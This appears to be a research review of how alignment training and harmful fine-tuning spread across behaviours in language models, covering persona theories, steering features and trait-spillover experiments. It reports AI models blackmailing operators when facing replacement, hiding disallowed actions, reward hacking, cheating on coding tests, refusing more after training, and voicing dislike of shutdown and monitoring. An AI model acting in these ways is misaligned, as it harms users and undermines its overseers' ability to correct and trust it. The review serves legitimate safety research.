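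Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement, since Lindsey leads research at Anthropic on the inner workings of these models, but the post sets out research priorities and does not compare good and bad training. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents could come from safety training that failed to spread, or from other training that rewarded the wrong thing.

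### Safety training that spread

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the asymmetry. In that dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice, in ordinary chat. A model trained on this advice also behaved well when it faced a dilemma itself and had tools to act with. It needed about a twenty-eighth as much data as the model trained on dilemmas it faced itself, and it did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of misconduct was 19%.

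Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document finetuning to teach the constitution, and added fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. In a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI obtained broad gains with a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated realistic conversations about fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real, and the model should withdraw the claim. These conversations made up 5% of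 the reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 60.7 out of 100, against 40.6 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant. The average gain on these other evaluations was about 0.45 times the gain on the training task, but this ratio is only a rough guide to how widely the training spread because the evaluations use different scales.

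In a further experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0. On a test from research on emergent misalignment, it scored 87.7 against the baseline's 84.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, the overall result is close to the reverse of experiments in which training on bad medical advice led to misconduct on other subjects.

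Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The gains were smaller, averaging 3.6 points, on the sixteen evaluations that used prompts from real users.

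*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also found that the effects of corrective training can spread. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which would have discouraged methods that fitted only one.

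The claim that harmful training spreads broadly is also too simple, because such training affects some prompts more than others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. Misconduct was more common on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

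### Little room to improve

Good training may spread just as far as bad training but go unnoticed because most models already behave well. If a model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, good training can lower that rate by at most one percentage point, while bad training can raise it by up to 99. Wang and colleagues used correct advice as a control, but GPT-4o's ordinary answers were already so good that this training could hardly have made them look better.

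Measuring the share of failures that training removes makes results from different starting points easier to compare. OpenAI's health-only training raised the score on one set of alignment questions from 94.0 to 98.3 and the score for not cheating at coding from 13.6 to 40.0. The coding gain is about six times as large in points, but it removed only 31% of the shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 72% for the alignment questions.

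A better test starts from a model with plenty of room to improve. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The researchers trained each copy of it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 safe replies to one kind of request, either for harassment or for help with illegal acts. They removed examples that overlapped with a second kind of harm, such as weapons, so that they could test the models on it. The narrowly trained models did significantly better than the original on a general safety benchmark and on the filtered-out kinds of harm.

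A habit of refusing could explain much of that result. But the safe replies came in four versions, each based on a different ethical outlook, and the outlook spread too. For example, a model trained on narrow replies based on judging actions by their consequences later agreed more with general statements of that view than with statements about following moral rules.

A well-behaved model has little room to improve, which probably explains why training it on correct advice appears to do nothing. This cannot explain why the dilemma training failed, because the model trained on advice did better on the same audits, so improvement was possible.

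### How surprising the examples are

Bad examples may also change a model more than good ones because the model is less likely to produce them already. In a simplified choice between one good reply and one bad one, each training step pushes the model towards the reply in the example with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that reply. If the model gives the good reply 99% of the time, an example of the bad reply pushes it 99 times as hard as an example of the good one.

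This may be why the first set of dilemmas taught Claude so little. The model already resisted 78% of the time in the tests. If it did about as well in the training scenarios, filtering removed roughly the worst fifth of its replies, and the model then learned to imitate the rest. The replies written under the ethical prompt differed more from what the model would otherwise have produced, and training on them worked much better.

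Kutasov and colleagues also describe a kind of inoculation prompting in reverse. They used a system prompt that makes misconduct more likely by telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training on well-behaved replies reduced later misconduct more when this prompt came before the replies than when it was absent. The prompt made the good replies less expected, so the model had more to learn from them.

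Other results limit this explanation. In the trivia experiments, the least probable wrong answers did not misalign DeepSeek the most. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although obvious errors are presumably more surprising. OpenAI's reinforcement learning strengthened replies that the model itself had produced, yet it still had broad effects.

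Surprise also depends on the starting model. Good conduct is surprising in a model that behaves badly, which may be why a small amount of secure code was enough to realign a model trained on insecure code. To the extent that surprise explains the asymmetry, training spreads further when it changes a model's usual conduct than when it confirms it, whether that conduct is good or bad.

### Uniform safety data

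Safety examples often share a format in which a user makes a harmful request in chat and the assistant declines. On the regression account, training could then tie much of the good conduct to that format, so the conduct would weaken when the format changed.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their chat-based safety training. They did not change the users' requests, and the tools did not help answer them. Misconduct in the agentic dilemmas still fell slightly but significantly faster during training, which suggests that the absence of tools had been part of the cue.

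Harmful training also spreads further when its data is more varied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. Uniform data should therefore limit the spread of both kinds of training, so it can't fully explain a difference between them. Insecure code is a very uniform dataset, and OpenAI's health conversations shared a single domain, yet training on each had broad effects.

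The two datasets may differ in how closely their examples resemble the tests. Examples of refusing harmful requests have little in common with a test in which an agent discovers, halfway through a task, that it could blackmail someone. The advice dataset was uniform in format, but like the tests, it dealt with the temptation to break rules for a reasonable goal.

### Reasons and responses

A correct reply does not always show why the model gave it. Kutasov and colleagues note that in many of the first transcripts, the model ignored the chance to misbehave. An honest agent might do this, but so might one that had not noticed the chance. The ethical prompt led the model to discuss its values, which ruled out some of the other explanations.

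*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrated the ambiguity with a toy dataset about cheese. One Llama model was first trained on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both were then trained on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had weaker effects.

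The same researchers then trained models on documents explaining why an AI should not cling to its own existence or goals, followed by demonstrations of good conduct in short chats. They tested the models as company email agents that might be replaced. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and from 54% to 7% in another. With demonstrations that included written reasoning but no documents, misconduct fell only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

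Teaching reasons may help more by reducing the number of demonstrations needed than by extending good conduct to situations that demonstrations cannot cover. When Li, Wichers and colleagues used as many as 80,000 demonstrations, those with written reasoning caught up in the second model, and misconduct approached zero with or without the documents. Documents could also help without giving reasons, since adding detailed sub-rules to a list of five rules improved conduct in the dilemmas. Explanations were better at stopping the models from distorting a safety rule to justify harm. In the first model, they reduced this behavior from 20% to 2%, compared with 12% for sub-rules.

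OpenAI's results are also difficult to attribute to reasons alone, because its training rewarded good replies without adding documents to explain them. The results depended on the standard for the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the beneficial traits, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, compared with none when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness.

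Insecure code contains no explanation either, but a hidden flaw that nobody requested suggests a motive. Almost any competent assistant would write secure code. This difference could make bad examples more informative than good ones, even when neither includes reasoning. The control in which users wanted insecure code for teaching fits this idea, since it gave the same code an innocent motive.

### Undoing earlier training

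Harmful fine-tuning may be easier because it only has to remove good conduct that earlier training added. If so, a general drift towards the base model would make bad conduct appear to spread more and would counteract training for good conduct. Later experiments measure this drift directly.

Some evidence suggests that training for good conduct spreads less than training for bad conduct. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on human answers to the same chemistry questions, using either the answers readers had upvoted most or those they had downvoted most. Both sets made models broadly misaligned, but the unpopular answers did so more. Malice in the popular answers is unlikely to explain the misalignment they caused, so fine-tuning on human text may have displaced some of the models' earlier training. The difference between the two sets is therefore a better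 measure of what models learned from the unpopular answers than the total misalignment those answers caused.

Kutasov and colleagues likewise suspect that a model falls back on its pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. If so, science fiction about treacherous machines would shape how it completes a dramatic story about its own replacement. They used their fictional stories to try to change the expectations the model had picked up in pretraining.

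But removing earlier safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also took models trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned them on bad advice, and these became broadly misaligned too. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the corresponding good advice did not misalign it, though it would have if any fine-tuning were enough to remove its safety training.

It is not clear how to make good conduct harder to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a model that was given extra text about well-behaved AI during pretraining. The model started with a lower rate of misconduct, but harmful fine-tuning misaligned it as readily as it did the other three models in the study. OpenAI found more resistance in a model that had been through the beneficial-trait training. After training on bad medical advice, that model lost 8 points on a misalignment test, while a model from before reinforcement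 learning lost 36. Their losses on the main benchmark of medical questions were closer, at 31 and 35 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, because the comparison model had undergone none.

### What a matched comparison would need

Most comparisons of good and bad training change several things at once. Insecure-code experiments use supervised training on a few thousand examples and start from a well-behaved model. OpenAI's study used reinforcement learning over many domains, and Anthropic's best results came from documents, stories and carefully revised advice. These comparisons therefore cannot show that the outcomes differed because the conduct was good or bad.

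A fair test would start from a model that behaves well about half the time, so it has equal room to improve or worsen. Each training prompt would have a good reply and a bad one, similar in length, style and amount of reasoning, and the starting model would be about equally likely to give either. One copy of the model would train on the good replies, another on the bad, and a third on neutral replies to measure drift. The tests would then move gradually away from the training topic. To measure leakage, every training prompt would carry the same tag, and the tests would include prompts with and without it.

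Several studies meet some of these conditions. Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect advice, but GPT-4o started near the top of the scale, so it had little room to improve. The chemistry experiment used the same questions for both sets of answers, but the popular answers showed good chemistry, not unusually good character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, measures how far each dataset moves the model from its starting point on eight kinds of misconduct, and reports refusals and loss of ability separately. This controls well for drift, but a harmless dataset is a neutral comparison, not the opposite of malicious advice, which would be advice better than the model normally gives.

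The model that Del Pinal and colleagues used would be a suitable starting point, since it had not learned to refuse and narrow safety training improved it broadly. Researchers could train a second copy on equally narrow, equally unexpected harmful replies and compare how far the effects spread.

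## The argument that values spread through a model's picture of itself

Researchers often explain broad misconduct by saying that narrow training has changed a model's character. The same idea supports an argument that values should leak more than other traits:

1. Fine-tuning shifts what kind of assistant the model represents itself as being.
2. Examples that involve values are stronger evidence about an assistant's character than examples of styles, facts or skills.
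3. The model uses the same picture of itself on every prompt, cued or not.
4. Therefore, values leak more.

A model's "picture of itself" here means whatever in the network determines which character its replies express. The argument doesn't require the model to be conscious, or even to describe itself accurately.

### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of the first premise, though it credits the idea to many earlier writers. Pretraining on stories, speeches and forum threads teaches a network to imitate many kinds of people, because the next words are easier to predict when the network can tell what sort of person is speaking. Training it as a chatbot then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would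 give that reply to that prompt, since training should make the Assistant more like that character.

The strictest form of this account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. If x is the prompt, y the reply and c a possible character, each example changes the probability of c according to

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × p(c).

Suppose the network initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being a saboteur and 99% to it being a careful programmer. A saboteur puts a security flaw in half of its programs, and a careful programmer in 1%. One flawed program then raises the probability of a saboteur to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the probability would hardly have changed. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way, and compare it to praising a child for playing a bully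 in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully.

Real fine-tuning takes far more than two examples, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the argument somewhat too strong. Inoculation doesn't favor their explanation over others either, because it also works for writing in capital letters, which reveals little about character. Tan and colleagues' explanation, that inoculation leaves the model less to learn, applies to both values and capital letters.

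### Finding a character inside the network

If fine-tuning changes the Assistant's character, the change should be visible in the network's internal activity. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks one layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text produced 2.1 million features. They ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned copies on 44 prompts and picked out 1,000 features whose average activity rose after the harmful training.

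A rise in activity could be a side effect, so Wang and colleagues also tested the features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature to the network's activity while it writes. Ten features made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned copies behave better when subtracted. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison, and it rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their tests detected any misconduct.

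Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and different features led to different kinds of misconduct. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. No single feature matched the pattern of misconduct that any harmful dataset had caused. Many of the features stay active over long stretches of a document, so they may represent the kind of text the network is writing, and the assistant's character only indirectly.

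*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features for being an assistant in four models with public weights. These features are closer to a picture of the self. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates.

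Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Li and colleagues describe the method as taking the difference between a network's activity under a system prompt that asks for an evil assistant and its activity under one that asks for a kind assistant. The same method can produce vectors for sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that these vectors cause the corresponding behaviour, and that training data and prompts can both strengthen or weaken them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found vectors for four traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these could still steer the finished chat model.

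These results fit the idea that chatbot training selects from characters the network has already learned. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training builds from scratch. If so, current methods would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

### Self-descriptions after harmful training

If training changes a model's picture of itself, the change might also show in what the model writes about itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. After each stage, the models rated themselves in four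 ways. For one of these, they answered an unrelated question in either of two languages, each standing for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". The table gives averages across the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Most recent training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
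| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the harmfulness score was 0.07. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, as the first premise predicts. But in the trivia models, the self-ratings mostly returned to normal while the answers stayed fairly harmful. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which kept only the worst of ten answers to each question. Even so, a model's description of itself can evidently recover before its behavior does.

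Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the self-ratings may also be a learned behaviour like any other. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might simply give the wrong answer when asked whether it is harmless. That would help explain why the trivia models rated themselves so much worse than the code models.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked misaligned models "Who are you?" a hundred times each. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the misaligned ones gave dozens and often failed to name their own developer. Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful training destabilises the assistant's character rather than installing a coherent evil one. This supports the first premise only in a weaker form, because a destabilised character gives less reason to expect one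 particular value to appear everywhere.

### Harmless examples that change the character

The second premise fits the evidence less well, because examples with no obvious moral content can also change a model's character a good deal. In the original bird-name experiment, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues published in 2025, training on archaic names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as Marks and colleagues report. This was true for part of the late 19th century. The training answers were facts about birds, but few people other than 19th-century writers would give them. (With enough clean data, as Clarke and colleagues found, this persona appears only for the user whose name accompanied the archaic answers.)

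Training a model on biographical answers about Hitler caused misalignment. No single detail, such as a fondness for Wagner, is harmful, but together the details identify him.

Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which they claimed to be conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the models then expressed preferences that were not in the training text, including sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for autonomy and lasting memory. The change was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models, and all of them stayed cooperative on practical tasks. Because the training text was about the models themselves, this is good evidence that changing a model's self-description can also give it new preferences. It is less clear whether its behavior changes to match. *When AI Says It Feels* also reports experiments with related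 text about autonomy and inner perception, in which sycophancy, accuracy under pressure from a user and willingness to commit to an answer did not change together across models.

The important factor is therefore how much more likely one character is than another to give the reply. This ratio is high for an unrequested security flaw and for an archaic bird name. It is probably close to 1 for capitals, but also for many value-laden replies, such as refusing to help poison someone, which almost any assistant would do. The second premise is therefore true of only some values and some styles.

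Even a high ratio explains only breadth, meaning why a model trained on a saboteur's code would acquire a saboteur's other habits. The model might still show those habits only when the cue is present. A style can also spread beyond its cue without implying anything else about character. If the Assistant becomes a character who writes in capitals, it will write that way with or without the cue.

The argument can explain leakage only if some traits vary more between situations than others. The definition of a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides such a difference. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values in both settings. A network that had learned this from human writing might associate a cued style with the situation and a cued value with the speaker.

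A small calculation shows what would follow. Let the level of a trait under the cue be m + d, where m is shared by all prompts and d belongs to the cue. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, both are expected to be zero, with independent normal errors of variance σ_m² and σ_d². If cued training then shows that m + d equals 1, the best estimate of m is

σ_m² ÷ (σ_m² + σ_d²).

Without the cue, only m remains, so this is also the leakage ratio. Suppose honesty varies four times as much between people as between one person's situations, and the reverse is true of formality. The ratio would then be 0.8 for honesty and 0.2 for formality. But clean examples that show m to be zero would reduce both ratios to zero. In this form, the argument predicts that values leak more than styles only when the training data lacks such examples, which is roughly the pattern in the inoculation experiments of Dymkiewicz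 and colleagues.

### One picture or several

Some evidence suggests that a model's single picture of itself affects its responses to many kinds of prompt. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would solve an easy probability problem, and tails meant it would plan how to poison a city's water supply. When the model had to continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, while the underlying pretrained model chose the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. These preferences don't affect everything the model writes, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued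 the request as part of a computer file.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the shared component inside their fine-tuned models. They replaced the activity in one layer with activity from the model before fine-tuning, either at the system prompt or at the short header that introduces every reply and is the same whatever the prompt. Replacing activity at the system prompt had more effect on traits that stayed with their training prompt, while replacing it at the header had more effect on traits that had spread.

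They also tried to make traits spread. They first trained a model so that its replies to ordinary web text under a "playful" system prompt matched its default replies, and then trained a new trait into it. The table shows the resulting narrowness scores, where lower means a wider spread.

| First stage of training | Distance from default persona | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
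| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Two other prompts matched to each other | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the playful prompt to the default removed most of the narrowness for sycophancy and all of it for reward hacking, but only about a sixth of it for goblins. This looks like good evidence that values spread through the shared picture more than verbal tics do. However, in the last row, an intervention that barely changed the distance still moved two of the scores by 7 to 9 points, so the evidence calls for some caution.

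The difference could also come from the training data. The goblin replies answered many kinds of request, so the system prompt was one of the few things they all shared. The sycophancy examples all used one kind of maths problem. If the regression account is right, a trait taught on a single task should depend more on that task and less on the prompt.

Other results suggest that a cue can bring out a separate picture the model has of itself. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model on an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on incorrect answers. Either a trigger from training or a prompt that suited the character could bring out the misalignment. A more direct example comes from GPT-4.1, which still answered "Who are you?" normally after training on insecure code. When Tagade and colleagues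 added an instruction to respond as a Python string, it no longer described itself normally. The instruction changed the model's self-description as well as its conduct, so conditional misalignment may come from a conditional picture of the self.

Li and colleagues argue against the idea of a general evil persona. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between misconduct and distance from the training data averaged −0.75. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08. A persona that applied to every prompt should produce a result closer to −0.08. However, that average covers large differences between models, whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

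The internal measurements are harder to reconcile with a single picture of the self. In an OLMo model, the directions associated with misalignment after medical and financial training were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

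### Training a model to recognise its own writing

If a model has a single picture of itself that affects its behavior everywhere, strengthening that picture in one setting should protect the model in others. Tagade and colleagues tested this in GPT-4.1 and two open models. They trained each model on 2,000 examples to pick its own summary of a news article over one by an older Claude model. Harmful fine-tuning had reduced accuracy on this task to about chance in almost every case.

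Self-recognition training reduced misalignment, but so did three other kinds of training. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic tastes had raised its average misalignment score to 0.49. Further training on self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge reduced the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. In the Qwen model, self-recognition training reduced misalignment the least of the four. Rapid realignment may also depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in reply length.

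Self-recognition training worked better as a prevention. Of the kinds of extra training given before the harmful training, it was the only one that improved all four measures of GPT-4.1's conduct. Training Qwen first on correct financial or medical advice made it more misaligned after later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition training was not always the best prevention, but it never made a model's conduct substantially worse.

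Tagade and colleagues also tested the same summaries with random labels, so that the model learned nothing reliable about which ones it had written. Training on these labels increased misalignment in both open models, whether it came before or after the harmful training. All the answers were single digits, as in the original version, so their length cannot explain why one version helped and the other did harm. But about half of the random labels were false, and training on false answers can itself cause misalignment. A useful control would be to train on random answers to a task unrelated to identity, such as counting words.

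Tagade and colleagues also removed Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name, from the harmful training. Misalignment fell with all three datasets, and by more than half with the financial one. They take this as evidence that misalignment works through the assistant's identity. But if the prompt was present in the tests, conditionalization would predict the same fall, like the one Riché and Warncke found when they swapped one ordinary assistant prompt for another.

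### A general change may simply be easier

A rival account of why values spread does not involve the model's picture of itself. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by giving bad advice in general or only on medicine. The narrower behaviour also requires learning to limit the bad advice to medicine, which nothing in the data rewards. This is the same reasoning as in the regression account, except that the weaker feature is the medical topic instead of the cue.

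*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some support for this argument. It tested 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during harmful fine-tuning, and none improved broad alignment while fitting the harmful data equally well. The tests covered one model and one dataset, so other methods may still find a narrow solution.

The two accounts overlap. Marks and colleagues themselves argue that networks reuse existing characters because this is a simple way to fit the training data, much as evolution reused the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. On that view, the general solution is simple because of the Assistant's character. But under the simplicity account, the simplest thing to change could equally be a shared tone or a habit of giving bad answers.

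The simplicity and self-picture arguments differ most clearly on styles. Writing in capitals everywhere is simpler than writing in capitals only after a tag, so simplicity alone predicts that styles will leak as much as values when both are equally easy for the network to produce. The self-picture argument predicts that values will still leak more. It also explains why the Hitler data causes misalignment. Simplicity doesn't explain why training on harmless answers about music should lead to harmful answers, unless the network already connects the two through a person.

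Another prediction of the self-picture argument is that values will stop leaking if the character cannot change during training, while plain styles will continue to leak. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by penalizing any change in the model's replies under a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. But the penalty preserves all of the model's replies under that persona, not only those that express character. It therefore works much like clean data, and would presumably have kept a style such as writing in capitals from leaking too.

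Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, restricted training to a few layers, which is closer to the experiment we need. They measured only breadth, with no cue to remove. For each pair of topics, they related the rate of a trait on the training topic to its rate on the other topic by

Φ⁻¹(rate on other topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A larger β means that the rate on the other topic rises faster as the model learns the trait. When training could change every layer, models from several families fell close to the same line for each pair.

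For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a smaller β than training only the first three in all ten pairs of topics. From medicine to home repairs, for example, β was 0.37 when the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when the first three were. The self-picture argument can explain this, because Wang and colleagues found the persona features in the middle layers of GPT-4o, and training only the last layers doesn't change how the middle layers respond to a given text. But sycophancy, which is just as much a matter of character, appeared about as often on new topics as on the training topic, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

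The same experiments provide little support for the simplicity account, which holds that training spreads because general solutions need smaller changes to the weights. If so, penalising large weights more heavily should favour those solutions and increase β. But in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, β varied by at most 0.13 for any pair of topics across all the penalties tested.

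## Experiments that compare the spread of many traits

Most of the experiments so far compared one or two traits at a time. Several projects in 2026 instead applied one method to many traits, or to one trait on many topics. They measured spillover, the change that training one trait causes in another, or breadth, the spread of a trait from topic to topic. None measured leakage, because their training prompts had no special cue that a test could remove.

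Their results still bear on the argument about a model's picture of itself. If values spread because they belong to one character, then training one value should change other values more than training a taste or a style of reasoning does. Measuring many traits also shows how much a model changes regardless of what the training is about.

### A matrix of 24 traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made three models show each of 24 traits in turn and measured what happened to the other 23. The traits include power-seeking, spitefulness, honesty, sycophancy, a taste for beauty and a habit of weighing probabilities. The models were a Qwen chat model with 9 billion parameters, the base model it came from, and Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

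The experimenters used four methods to produce a trait, though not all of them on every model. They asked for the trait in a system prompt, put eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or rewarded the trait with reinforcement learning. A language model then scored the replies to at least 100 test questions per trait on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the tests for different traits distinct, the experimenters also scored every reference answer for all the other traits and replaced questions that measured several traits.

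The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(after eliciting A) − z_B(before),

where z_B is the average over the test questions of

log[(s + 0.5) ÷ (100.5 − s)] ÷ σ_B.

Here s is the score of one reply, and σ_B is the standard deviation of the logarithm for that trait. Dividing by σ_B puts all the traits on a common scale. The logarithm stretches the ends of the score range. Before the division, a rise from 95 to 99 counts for 1.34, more than a rise from 50 to 75, which counts for 1.09. Without the logarithm, changes in a trait that a chat model already shows almost all the time would barely register.

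In the median run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as far as the trait the experimenters targeted, counting rises and falls alike. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model. It compares different traits under the same conditions, so it is not a leakage ratio.

Hunter and colleagues left out runs that barely changed the trait being trained. In both chat models, fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for the user or care for animals, probably because the scores were already so high. The fine-tuning results therefore include few attempts to make a chat model kinder.

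### Agreement between models and between methods

Different models fine-tuned on the same examples showed similar patterns of spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between one model's results and those of the other two. The patterns from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were less similar, with a correlation of 0.42, even though both methods targeted the same traits in the same models.

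The training data may explain much of this. All three models learned from the same 50 answers, most of them written by Claude. An answer written to show one trait also has a tone, a length and a degree of confidence, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never elicit a single trait cleanly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the reward depends only on the target trait, so the answers' other features will differ.

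If the model's final character were all that mattered, the training method shouldn't make so much difference. A spiteful assistant's other habits should be much the same however it became spiteful.

### Change that does not depend on the trait

Some of the spillover does not depend on which trait was trained. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and they estimate it for each trait by averaging how much that trait changed when models were trained on each of the others. Drift predicted the results of fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58, so knowing the average effect of fine-tuning is enough to predict the results fairly well, even without knowing which trait a run targeted.

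In the Qwen chat model, the traits drifted back towards the base model. Drift across the 24 traits correlated with the difference between the two models at 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. This supports the suspicion that fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training, and explains how good conduct can weaken without any bad examples.

As a control, the experimenters also fine-tuned each model on three datasets built the same way but not designed to teach any trait. In the Qwen chat model, this control training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The table gives the changes in three traits that drifted substantially.

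| Trait in the Qwen chat model | Average change from training other traits | Change from neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Neutral training moved these traits in the same direction but only a fifth to a third as far, so fine-tuning on any data at all accounts for only that share of the drift in these cases. The rest occurred only when the training answers showed a marked trait, whichever trait it was, perhaps because such answers differ from a chat model's usual ones and push it further from its earlier training.

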